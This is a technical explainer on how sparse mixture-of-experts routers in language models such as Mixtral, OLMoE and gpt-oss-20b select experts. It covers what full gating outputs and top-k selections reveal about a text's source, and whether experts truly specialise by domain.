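# Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Reveal Where a Text Comes From? Routing Signals and Expert Specialisation

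## How a sparse mixture-of-experts layer chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. A small component called the router selects which ones run. Many of today's large language models have this design, and their routers select different experts for different texts. This raises the questions of whether the selections reveal that a passage comes from a physics paper, a computer program or a French web page, and whether different experts specialise in different kinds of text, as their name suggests.

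A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each token travels through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network, so a bigger network means more computation for every token.

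A sparse mixture-of-experts layer can add parameters without a matching increase in computation, because it uses only a handful of its experts at each position in the text. The idea of mixing experts goes back to the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the sparse version work at scale, training language models with up to thousands of experts. Their models were recurrent networks, which transformers later displaced. In a transformer, the experts replace the feed-forward network, and each expert is itself a feed-forward network, often a smaller one.

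### One token through one layer

Take a single token that has just passed through attention. Its hidden state *h* is a list of 2,880 numbers in OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b and 4,096 numbers in Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The router is a matrix *W* with one row for each expert. Multiplying the two gives one raw score per expert, the router logits:

*g* = *W h*

The logit of expert *i* is the dot product of row *i* of the router's weight matrix with the hidden state *h*, so it is large when *h* has a large component in the direction of that row. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes routing this way for most recent models. The router has access to the text only through *h*.

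The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. For a layer with *E* experts,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ) / (exp(*g*₁) + … + exp(*g*_E)).

These *E* numbers are the full gating output. The layer then keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, which is top-k selection, and runs only those. It multiplies the output of each selected expert by a mixing weight *m*ᵢ and adds the results:

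*y* = sum, over the selected experts, of *m*ᵢ × Expertᵢ(*h*)

Finally, the layer adds *y* to the token's hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so expert 5 in one layer has no connection with expert 5 in the next.

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two, and the logits for some token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so only the first two experts run. Some models use 0.64 and 0.24 as the mixing weights, while others rescale them to add up to one, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

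The layer computes a score for every expert, including those it doesn't select. Researchers can therefore record its routing as anything from the full set of scores to just a list of the selected experts. The next section compares these records.

Gradient descent trains the router and experts together with the rest of the network, mainly to predict the next token. No one assigns subjects to the experts, and training uses no labels such as "chemistry" or "Python", so any specialisation by subject that develops is a by-product.

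### Three real models

Research on routing often uses three models with public weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes a model with a few large experts per layer. OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI, has many small experts per layer. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024, *OLMoE*) released its training data along with its weights, so researchers often choose it for this kind of study. The figures for the third model, gpt-oss-20b, come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

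| | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| Experts selected per token | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Possible selections in one layer | 28 | 4,426,165,368 | 35,960 |
| Share of tokens per expert if use were even | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Parameters, total | 47 billion | 6.9 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 1.3 billion | 3.6 billion |
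| Mixing weights add up to one | yes | no | yes |

Each router in gpt-oss-20b is a 32 by 2,880 matrix, and all 24 together make up about a ten-thousandth of the model's parameters.

Newer models have larger pools of experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 routed experts per layer in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives part of the reason. It argues that with only 8 or 16 experts, each expert inevitably receives tokens covering very different kinds of knowledge and has to pack all of it into one set of parameters. The paper's remedy is to split each expert into several smaller ones and select proportionally more of them, which keeps the computation the same but greatly increases the number of possible combinations. Selecting 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Splitting each of those experts into four gives 64 experts with 8 selected,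 as in OLMoE, and more than four billion combinations.

A large number of possible expert combinations lets the experts specialise but does not guarantee that they will. It also gives the router many more ways to route two texts slightly differently.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores, also affect what routing can reveal. Dai and colleagues reasoned that all text needs some common knowledge, which several experts would otherwise each have to learn. A few always-active experts could, on this reasoning, hold that knowledge once and free the rest to specialise. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines a DeepSeekMoE model with two shared experts and 64 routed ones, of which the router selects six.

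Later tests found that a shared expert did not improve model quality. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and adds a shared expert, and the shared version performed slightly worse. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of more than 2,000 training runs, found that an always-active expert at best left performance unchanged and often lowered it. These results leave open whether the routed experts became more specialised. A shared expert runs on every token, so the fact that it ran carries no information about the text.

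The other part is load balancing, the training pressure that spreads tokens over the experts. Without it, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explained that this imbalance reinforces itself, because an expert that receives more tokens trains faster, becomes more useful, and so receives still more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues turned load balancing off, all tokens in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some, but nearly all the others took up memory without being used. Load balancing also reduces delays, because experts usually sit on different processors and an overloaded one holds up the rest.

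The common cure adds a penalty to the training objective. For each expert, multiply the fraction *f*ᵢ of tokens that it receives by the average probability *P*ᵢ that the softmax gives it, add these products up, and multiply the sum by the number of experts:

*L* = *E* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + … + *f*_E*P*_E)

The penalty is 1 if each token goes to one expert and use is perfectly even, and *E* if every token goes to the same expert with probability 1. DeepSeek introduced another method, which adds a small bias to each expert's score and adjusts it during training to even out the loads.

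Balancing does not necessarily prevent experts from specialising, because the penalty is computed over a whole batch of mixed text. An expert can take far more than its share of code as long as it takes less of something else. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect, however, that balancing hinders specialisation. Later sections cover its effects on routing and on models with deliberately separated data.

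### A bracket with three descriptions

Researchers use three kinds of category to describe what experts might specialise in, and they sometimes reach opposite conclusions about whether experts specialise because they have different kinds in mind.

A domain, or data source, is the body of text that an input comes from. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used domains from The Pile, a large public text collection that includes arXiv papers, abstracts from the medical database PubMed, philosophy papers and GitHub code. A token type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as the word "the" or a semicolon; gpt-oss-20b has about 201,000 of them. A feature is harder to define, but *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes it as a specific pattern in the input that a layer of the network encodes. The paper also makes the common working assumption that the layer encodes each feature as a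 direction in the space of its activations. Sarcasm could be a feature, as could a quotation that has opened and not yet closed.

A closing curly bracket in a physics paper written in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, can be described by its domain, its token type or a feature of the surrounding text. Its domain is arXiv, its token type is "}", and the feature is a formatting command that needs closing. These three properties don't always occur together. The same token type ends blocks of code on GitHub, the same feature occurs when someone types a formula into a question-and-answer site, and most tokens from arXiv are not brackets.

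*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes such an expert, expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE. It is active inside LaTeX formatting commands, where it strongly raises the probability of a closing bracket as the next token. A researcher who only counted tokens by source would probably find that it processes many tokens from arXiv and very few from novels, and could label it a "science" expert. Herbst and colleagues think that label is too broad, since the expert's function is to close brackets. They also leave open what a "domain" is for a language model. The human division of text into collections may have no counterpart inside the network.

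### Two questions that sound like one

Decodability is how well one can predict a property of the input, such as a text's source, from the routing, whatever each expert does. Expert specialisation is how much more an expert receives, or is needed for, one kind of input, such as text from one source, than others.

Decodability is far easier to achieve. Counting small words such as "by" and "to" is often enough to tell which of two authors wrote a long text, even though both authors use both words frequently.

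Routing can identify a text's source even when individual experts are not specialised in it. Suppose an expert receives 14% of the tokens in arXiv papers and 11% of the tokens in code. A single token gives almost no evidence of the source. Over a thousand tokens, the expected counts are 140 and 110, with a chance variation of about ten either way if the tokens were independent, so the difference is already noticeable. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its layers, and combining many small differences like this could identify the source with near certainty. Yet if the model processed equal amounts of both kinds of text, 44% of this expert's tokens would be code, so it would be odd to call it an arXiv expert.

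If some expert received tokens only from arXiv, its activity alone would identify an arXiv paper. Failure to predict sources from routing would therefore be strong evidence against domain experts, but success would not settle whether they exist. Interpretability researchers faced a similar problem in the late 2010s, when many of them trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read grammatical and other properties from a network's activations and found a great deal there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that work and warns that one still has to consider what can be concluded from the mere presence of information in a network.

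An expert can receive many of a domain's tokens without being needed for that domain. Muennighoff and colleagues measure domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that go to a given expert. A shared expert, which processes every token, would score 100% for every domain, so an expert's score for one domain is informative only when compared with its scores for others. Selection is also weak evidence that an expert affects the output much, because, as Herbst and colleagues point out, a selected expert may still produce an output close to zero and leave the token almost unchanged. Only removing an expert and seeing what gets worse can show whether the model needs it for some kind of text.

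Lo and colleagues ask whether these models are simple ensembles of similar experts or modular combinations of different ones. The answer matters to people who study how networks work internally. Single neurons in dense models tend to respond to several unrelated things, and the usual tool for separating the features, the sparse autoencoder, is an extra network that takes considerable compute to train for each layer. Observing routing takes no extra compute, because the model already routes every token. If each expert had a distinct subject, the list of selected experts would be a readable account of what the model is doing. An auditor could see whether a medical answer drew on the pharmacology expert or the fiction expert.

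Decodability without specialisation offers no such explanation, but it does matter for privacy. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, trained a decoder that reconstructs most of the words in short passages using only the lists of experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. Leaked routing records can therefore expose text even if nobody knows what any of those experts does.

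## What the full gating output contains that top-k selection drops

The full set of scores determines which experts are selected, so a list of those experts cannot contain more information about where a text comes from than the scores do, and it may contain much less.

### From hidden state to list of experts

The logits already contain less information than the hidden state *h*. In OLMoE, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, *h* has 2,048 numbers, and each router computes 64 weighted sums of them. At least 1,984 independent directions of the hidden state therefore have no effect on the logits. If physics papers and novels differed only in those directions at one layer, that layer's routing would be the same for both, though a later layer's router might respond to the difference.

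The softmax removes one more thing, a constant added to all the logits. The logits 5, 4, 3 and 2 give exactly the same gating output as 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the earlier example. Everything else survives, because

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = *g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ,

so the gating output fixes the gap between any two logits. The lost constant also depends on the hidden state and could in principle differ between sources. But it changes neither the layer's output nor the balancing penalty, so training does nothing to tie it to the text.

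Top-k selection keeps only the selected experts and their mixing weights. If the model rescales those weights to add up to one, only the ratios between them remain. A list of the selected experts without their weights also omits these ratios.

Information theory has a theorem about sequences of steps like these, the data-processing inequality. Let *D* be the source of the text. The mutual information *I*(*D*; *X*) measures how much, on average, observing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *D*. It is zero if *X* is unrelated to the source, and it equals the whole uncertainty, *H*(*D*), if *X* settles the matter. The inequality applies whenever someone computes *Z* from *Y* without any further access to *D*:

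*I*(*D*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *Y*)

In words, processing a signal cannot add information about its origin. For one token in one layer, with *S* for the selected set and *m* for the mixing weights, this gives

*I*(*D*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *S*, *m*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *p*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *g*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *h*) ≤ *H*(*D*).

The theorem ranks the records by how much information they contain about the source, but it doesn't give the size of the loss at each step, which might be nothing or nearly everything. It also compares only records of the same layer, so the lists of experts from all 16 layers of OLMoE may well contain more information than the full gating output of one layer. And it describes an ideal observer, whereas a real classifier with few labelled examples may do better with a short record than with a long and noisy one.

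The full gating output contains more information than the top-k selection for each token, but a routing profile of selection frequencies can separate texts that a profile of average gating outputs cannot. For example, a layer might have two experts and select one per token. In one text, every token has the gating output (0.6, 0.4). In another, half the tokens have (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.3, 0.7). The average gating output is (0.6, 0.4) for both texts, but expert 1 processes every token of the first text and only half the tokens of the second.

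### Two tokens that differ only below the cut

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two. One token has the gating output (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and another has (0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15). Experts 1 and 2 run for both tokens, with the same rescaled weights of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The gating outputs differ only in the values for experts 3 and 4, which don't run for either token.

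If every token from source A had the first gating output and every token from source B had the second, the full gating output of a single token would identify the source, but the selected experts and their weights would not, however long the text. Real sources overlap much more than this, but the example shows how top-k selection loses information. An unselected expert's score can change a lot without affecting which experts are selected, because the selection changes only when an unselected expert's score overtakes a selected one's.

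Models that do not rescale their mixing weights preserve a little more of the gating output. For example, a third token with the gating output (0.40, 0.24, 0.18, 0.18) again has rescaled weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Without rescaling, its weights are 0.40 and 0.24, which add up to 0.64 instead of 0.80. This sum shows that the unselected experts received 36% of the probability, but not how it was divided among them.

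OLMoE does not rescale the top-k probabilities after selection. In the discussion *Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?* on its Hugging Face page, the user sohampnow asked why, since Mixtral's code does rescale them. The reply was that the developers had not tested the choice and had kept the default of MegaBlocks, the software library they used.

Top-k selection can discard a large share of the gating probability. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained language models of about a billion parameters whose expert layers select 2 of 27 experts. With the usual softmax, the unselected experts held 66% of the probability on average, measured on 61 documents from a Wikipedia-based test set. In a model of 300 million parameters, they held 57%. This discarded share equals the total variation distance, a standard measure of how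 far apart two distributions are, between the full gating output and the rescaled weights of the selected experts.

A heavy tail is not necessarily informative. If the router always spread that 66% evenly over the 25 unselected experts, the tail would contain no information about the text.

### How much a list of experts can hold

A list of experts can still contain a good deal. A layer that selects *k* of *E* experts has C(*E*, *k*) possible sets, and a choice among *N* equally likely possibilities holds log₂ *N* bits. This gives a ceiling for each model:

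| | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected | 2 of 8 | 8 of 64 | 4 of 32 |
| Ceiling for one layer | 4.8 bits | 32.0 bits | 15.1 bits |
| Ceiling for all layers | 154 bits | 513 bits | 363 bits |

Identifying one of 200,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, takes about 17.6 bits if all are equally likely. The expert selection in one layer of that model can carry slightly less than this, while the selections in two layers together can carry more than enough. OLMoE has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so identifying one takes 15.6 bits, and the selection in a single layer can carry twice that.

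These figures are upper bounds, and actual routing stays well below them. A layer reaches its upper bound only if it uses every possible set equally often. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the actual figure for gpt-oss-20b by counting how often each set occurred in each layer. Their estimates for the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, compared with an upper bound of 363. The average is 8.6 bits per layer, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 380 of the 35,960 possible sets. The true total is lower still, because adding up the layers counts shared information more than once. Nuriyev and Kulp found that the selections in layers 1 to 7 share much of their information, whereas those around layer 11 share less with either the early or the late layers.

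These bits can also reflect features of the text other than its source, such as the current token, the grammar of the sentence or the topic. The same passage always produces the same routing, apart from rounding errors, so any variation in the record comes from the text. Identifying one of ten equally common sources takes only 3.3 bits. A ceiling of 15 bits is more than enough for that, but it does not show that the record contains this information.

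### Why a gating value is not the probability of a domain

The full gating output looks like a list of probabilities, and in the earliest mixture-of-experts models it was one. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs et al., 1991) describes a random switch that picks a single expert for each input. The gating output *p*ⱼ is the probability that the switch picks expert *j*, and that expert alone produces the answer.

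"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested a mixture of experts on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two acoustic measurements of each recording. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, and different experts came to handle different pairs without being assigned to them. Each run started with four or eight experts, but only two or three stayed in use.

Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, a memo whose journal version appeared in 1994, spelled out the statistics. The gating outputs are prior probabilities, because they depend on the input alone. Once the correct answer is known, Bayes' rule turns them into posterior probabilities. If expert *i* gave the correct answer the probability *L*ᵢ, its posterior is

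*r*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / (*p*₁*L*₁ + … + *p*_E*L*_E).

Training then moves each expert's score in proportion to *r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. Suppose the gating output is again (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and expert 3 gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 while the others gave it 0.1. The posteriors are 0.29, 0.17, 0.51 and 0.03, so the score of expert 3 goes up and the other three go down. In this scheme every expert computes an answer for every input, so an expert with a small gating value can gain a larger one by predicting well.

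*Mixtures-of-Experts*, a later handout by Jacobs (2008), describes the assumption behind this. Each data item is generated by one of several sub-processes in the environment, and the gating output gives the probability of each sub-process for a given input. The router would be a source classifier if the sub-processes were sources such as arXiv and GitHub, but training settles on whatever division helps to predict the answers. The vowel recordings came from men, women and children, who could be called the sources of the data, yet the experts divided the work by vowel pair.

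Today's language models also lack the features that made this reading exact. An expert in a transformer produces a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state, which later layers process further. No single expert predicts the next token, so *L*ᵢ does not exist. The layer also combines the outputs of several experts. Jacobs and colleagues deliberately avoided this design, arguing that experts whose outputs are added together learn to correct one another's errors, which tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case.

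In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) points out that a linear router followed by a softmax has the form of a multinomial logistic regression, the standard statistical model for sorting items into classes, with the experts as the classes. An ordinary logistic regression learns from examples whose classes are known, but a router is trained without being given the correct expert for each token.

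The gating value is misleading even as a probability of selecting an expert. In the four-expert example with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first expert has a gating value of 0.64, but top-2 selection runs it with certainty. Doubling all the logits raises the value to 0.87 and leaves the selected experts unchanged. The scale of the logits is a by-product of training and varies with the router's design. Brogueira and colleagues found that the typical spread of the scores was 0.86 in their softmax router and between 0.32 and 0.38 in three routers that used other formulas.

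### Turning routing into a guess about the source

Information about domains has to come from outside the model, in the form of labelled texts. One runs samples from each candidate source through the model, records how often each expert is active, and keeps these frequencies as the source's reference profile. For a new text, Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | routing) = P(routing | A) P(A) / sum, over all candidate sources *d*, of P(routing | *d*) P(*d*).

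The profiles supply P(routing | *d*). P(*d*) is how common each source was to begin with.

Suppose there are two sources, and a certain expert processes 30% of the tokens in source A and 20% of those in source B. When this expert runs on a token, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. When it does not run, they shrink by a factor of 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. For a text that really comes from A, the average gain per token in the logarithm of the odds is

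0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.028.

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, as the bit is for base-2 logarithms. At 0.028 nats, each token provides very little evidence, but the logarithms add up to 5.6 nats over 200 independent tokens, which multiplies the odds by about 280. A 200-token text from B would typically shift the odds the other way by a factor of about 170.

One expert with only a 1.5-fold preference can thus identify the source quite well. However, the figure of 280 to 1 is typical, and individual texts vary widely around it. In a 200-token text from A, 60 tokens use the expert on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. About one text in twenty from A would have fewer than 50 such tokens by chance, which would point to B.

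Prior odds matter as well. If only one document in a thousand came from A, evidence of 280 to 1 would raise the probability that a particular document came from A to just 22%.

Real tokens are not independent, which weakens the evidence. A paper that uses a symbol once tends to use it again, neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and successive layers respond to much the same things. If the 200 tokens provided only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, the odds would be about 4 to 1. A classifier that still multiplied all 200 factors would often pick the right source but be far too confident. Tokens from a single document may also reflect that document's peculiarities more than its source.

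The method can also choose only among sources it has profiles for. A system with profiles for only arXiv and GitHub would assign a cookery book to one of the two.

The same Bayes step works with full gating outputs in place of lists of experts, but it then requires estimating the distribution of *E* interdependent numbers for each source, which is much harder than estimating a set of frequencies. Researchers usually simplify by comparing average profiles or training a classifier on them. A later section gives the accuracy of these methods.

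### Softmax, sigmoid and sparse gates

The meaning of a "full gating output" depends on how a model turns logits into weights. The order of operations is the least important difference. Some implementations apply the softmax to all the logits and then select. Others select first and apply the softmax only to the selected logits, as the open-source library EasyDeL does for gpt-oss. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, write the two orders side by side. They always select the same experts, because the softmax preserves the ranking. They also give the same mixing weights if the model that applies the softmax first then rescales, since the sum over all experts cancels:

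*p*ᵢ / (sum of *p*ⱼ over the selected experts) = exp(*g*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*g*ⱼ) over the selected experts)

A model that selects the top-k experts before applying the softmax may never compute the full gating output when it runs, but anyone with access to the logits can compute it.

A sigmoid gate, which Brogueira and colleagues describe as the main alternative in production models, converts each logit separately with the function 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)). The logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which do not add up to one. Adding a constant to all the logits changes every value, so the sigmoid values preserve the constant that the softmax loses. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, note that a model with either a softmax or a sigmoid gate may rescale the selected values afterwards. After rescaling, the mixing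 weights preserve only the ratios between those values.

Sparse maps, by contrast, can give an expert a weight of exactly zero. The best known, sparsemax, subtracts a common threshold from all the logits and sets anything negative to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to one. For the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, it gives (1, 0, 0, 0), while the less sparse 1.5-entmax gives (0.83, 0.17, 0, 0).

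Such a map can set the tail to zero before top-k selection drops it. The two gating outputs that differed only below the cut were (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15). Sparsemax turns the logits behind both into (0.76, 0.24, 0, 0), so even a complete record of its output could not distinguish the two tokens.

Trained sparse routers are less sparse than this suggests. In the billion-parameter models of Brogueira and colleagues, the unselected experts held 46% of the probability with 1.5-entmax and 15% with sparsemax. Sparsemax left at least one unselected expert above zero in 79% of cases. The routers learned logits that lie closer together, which makes zeros rarer. None of the sparse maps produced a better language model than softmax, although the differences were small and each model was trained only once.

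### What trains the scores of unselected experts

In 1990s mixture-of-experts models, training adjusted every expert's score according to how useful that expert was. Modern training mostly lacks this feedback for unselected experts, though the details depend on the gate.

| Gate | Influence of next-token prediction on unselected scores | Influence of load balancing on them |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, rescaled weights (Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b) | None | Yes, through the penalty |
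| Softmax, weights not rescaled (OLMoE) | Only through the size of the whole tail | Yes, through the penalty |
| Sigmoid, rescaled weights | None | Depends on the method; none from biases alone |
| Sparse map, rescaled weights | Only through the common threshold, for experts above zero | Through the penalty, for experts above zero |

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the gradient of the prediction error with respect to each expert's score, for a softmax with rescaled weights. For a selected expert, the gradient depends on whether that expert's output would reduce the error compared with the blend. For an unselected expert, the gradient is exactly zero, because the expert never ran and its score has no effect on the blend.

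Yoon and colleagues apply their equation to OLMoE too, but it does not quite fit there. Without rescaling, a higher score for any unselected expert slightly shrinks the weights of all the selected ones. The prediction error therefore does influence the tail, with a gradient of

−*p*ⱼ × (sum, over the selected experts, of *p*ᵢ × ∂*L*/∂*p*ᵢ)

for the unselected expert *j*, where *L* is the prediction error. The sum in brackets is the same for every unselected expert. It can push the whole tail up or down, which makes the layer's contribution smaller or larger, but it cannot favour expert 3 over expert 4 because expert 3 would have been more useful. Something similar happens with sparse maps, where an unselected expert above zero affects the common threshold.

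The balancing penalty does reach the tail. Yoon and colleagues show that its gradient for expert *j* is proportional to

*p*ⱼ × (*f*ⱼ − average load),

where *f*ⱼ is the expert's share of the traffic and the average weights each expert's share by its gating value for this token. Take the gating output (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and suppose that experts 1 and 2 each receive 30% of the traffic and experts 3 and 4 each receive 20%. The weighted average is 28%, so the penalty lowers the scores of experts 1 and 2 and raises those of 3 and 4. It raises expert 3 three times as strongly as expert 4, but only because expert 3 already has three times the probability. What the token is about and what either expert could do with it play no part. With perfectly even traffic the gradient is zero.

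When a sparse map gives an expert a weight of exactly zero for a token, that expert gets no direct balancing gradient from the token. Brogueira and colleagues suspected that this might explain why sparsemax spread traffic less evenly than softmax. They trained smaller sparsemax and entmax models with the balancing penalty computed from softmax values, so that it reached every expert. Traffic became less even in both, which counts against that simple explanation.

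The scores of unselected experts still have some meaning, because the same row of the router's matrix produces an expert's score whether or not the expert runs. Training adjusts that row using the tokens the expert processes. A score just below the cutoff for expert 3 therefore suggests that the token's hidden state resembles, in some respects, those of tokens expert 3 usually receives.

Two experiments suggest that scores near and below the cut are a poor guide to an expert's usefulness, even if they reflect resemblance. When Brogueira and colleagues ran their softmax model with eight experts per token instead of the two it was trained with, its prediction error rose by 0.58 nats per token. The sparsemax model's error rose by only 0.02 nats, since it gave most of the additional experts no weight.

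Yoon and colleagues instead kept the number of experts fixed and varied which ones ran. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, they compared the router's choice with 32 alternative sets drawn from its 32 highest-scoring experts. They used correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and scored each set by the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On the 7% of tokens where the alternatives did poorly on average, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random pick. The best alternative raised the average probability of the actual next token from 40% to 61%, but this comparison overstates the gain because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the results.

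An expert's score can differ systematically between physics papers and novels even when it is a poor guide to the expert's usefulness, and that difference is enough to guess a text's source.

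## Why routing follows the model's internal representation of a text

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that because a router's scores depend only on the hidden state, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. They conclude that physics papers and novels use different experts because the model represents the two kinds of text differently, and that the routing mechanism itself does not divide text by subject.

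### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Because the router is linear, the logits of two tokens *a* and *b* differ by *W*(*h*ₐ − *h*_b). The paper's Proposition 1 limits the size of that difference:

‖*g*ₐ − *g*_b‖ ≤ ‖*W*Π‖ × ‖Π(*h*ₐ − *h*_b)‖ + ‖*W*(*I* − Π)(*h*ₐ − *h*_b)‖

Double bars around a vector mean its length. Π projects a vector onto the main directions of the data, which are the *r* perpendicular directions that account for most of the total squared length of the hidden states collected from many tokens. *I* − Π keeps the rest of the vector. ‖*W*Π‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector that lies in the main directions. The first term is the distance between the two tokens in the main directions times this worst-case stretch, and the second is the contribution from the remaining directions.

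To prove this, we split the difference between the hidden states into its main part and its leftover part and multiply both by *W*. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and the stretch factor limits how long *W* can make the main part.

A cruder bound, ‖*W*‖ × ‖*h*ₐ − *h*_b‖, would also hold, but it allows for directions that the router stretches strongly and in which real tokens hardly ever differ. Wang and colleagues compared the two bounds on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, keeping 1,200 main directions, which left out almost none of a typical difference between hidden states. The measured logit differences still fell far below both bounds, and the refined bound was not much tighter than the cruder one. The bounds are too loose to show that routing tracks the hidden state closely, so that evidence has to come from measurement. In five pretrained models, Wang and colleagues found that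 more similar hidden states went with more similar expert use, both for single tokens and for whole sequences.

The bound also concerns scores, but a small change in scores can abruptly change which experts are selected. The selection is sure to stay the same only while the logits move by less than the gap between the last selected expert and the first unselected one, divided by √2. With the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts selected, that margin is 0.71. Tokens near the cut have almost no margin. Wang and colleagues removed all but the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text and reran the tenth layer's router. The top-scoring expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Directions that contribute very little to the size of the hidden state therefore still decide many of the lower-ranked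 selections.

The inequality limits how much the scores of similar tokens can differ, but it doesn't require different tokens to have different scores. When Wang and colleagues plotted the similarity of two sequences' hidden states against the similarity of their expert use, the points for some models filled a triangle. Sequences with similar hidden states always used similar experts, while those with dissimilar hidden states sometimes used similar experts and sometimes different ones. This is expected because most directions of the hidden state have no effect on the scores. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity of expert use. The triangle supports sufficiency, but the dissimilar sequences that used similar experts are evidence against necessity, at least in the strict sense.

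### Why two collections look separated

The sequence-level test used 100 sequences of general web text from OpenWebText and 100 of mathematical web text from Nemotron-CC-Math. For each sequence, Wang and colleagues scaled every token's hidden state to length one, averaged these states, and counted how often the sequence used each expert. They then compared pairs of sequences by the cosine similarity of their average hidden states and of their expert frequencies. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers have the same proportions.

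Pairs of texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and their expert use was also less similar. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the specialists that earlier studies reported. Someone who looked only at the expert counts would have seen two groups of texts whose most-used experts differed, and might have concluded that the model has mathematics experts.

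A text's mean hidden state determines its mean router logits, because the mean of *W h* over a text equals *W* times the mean *h*. The mean logits of two sources therefore differ by *W*(*m*_A − *m*_B), where *m*_A and *m*_B are the sources' mean hidden states. If those hidden-state means are equal, the mean logits are equal too, whatever weights the router has learned.

Even an untrained router would separate the two collections. If the entries of *W* were independent draws from a normal distribution, the squared distance between two tokens' logits would on average be proportional to the squared distance between their hidden states. With 64 experts, it would typically be within about 18% of that average. Random weights would therefore roughly preserve the distances between hidden states, so two sources with distinct hidden states would also get distinct logits. The companion paper *Depth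 scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (2026) shows that a randomly initialised router spreads tokens over the experts when the hidden states are diverse and sends them to the same few experts when the hidden states collapse towards one another. That paper is about balance, but the same reasoning applies to sources, so a difference in routing between two bodies of text is not evidence that the router has learned to tell them apart.

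The test is limited because mathematical pages differ from ordinary ones in vocabulary and symbols as well as in subject. Two collections that share most of their words would be a harder test.

### What load balancing takes out

Hidden states in one layer often have a large component in common. We can write each as *h* = μ + ξ, where μ is the same for every token and ξ is the token's own deviation. The logit of expert *i* is then the sum of an offset *o*ᵢ and a term that depends on the token. The offset is the dot product of μ with the expert's row of the router's weight matrix. If μ is large and the offsets differ, the same experts get the highest logits for nearly every token.

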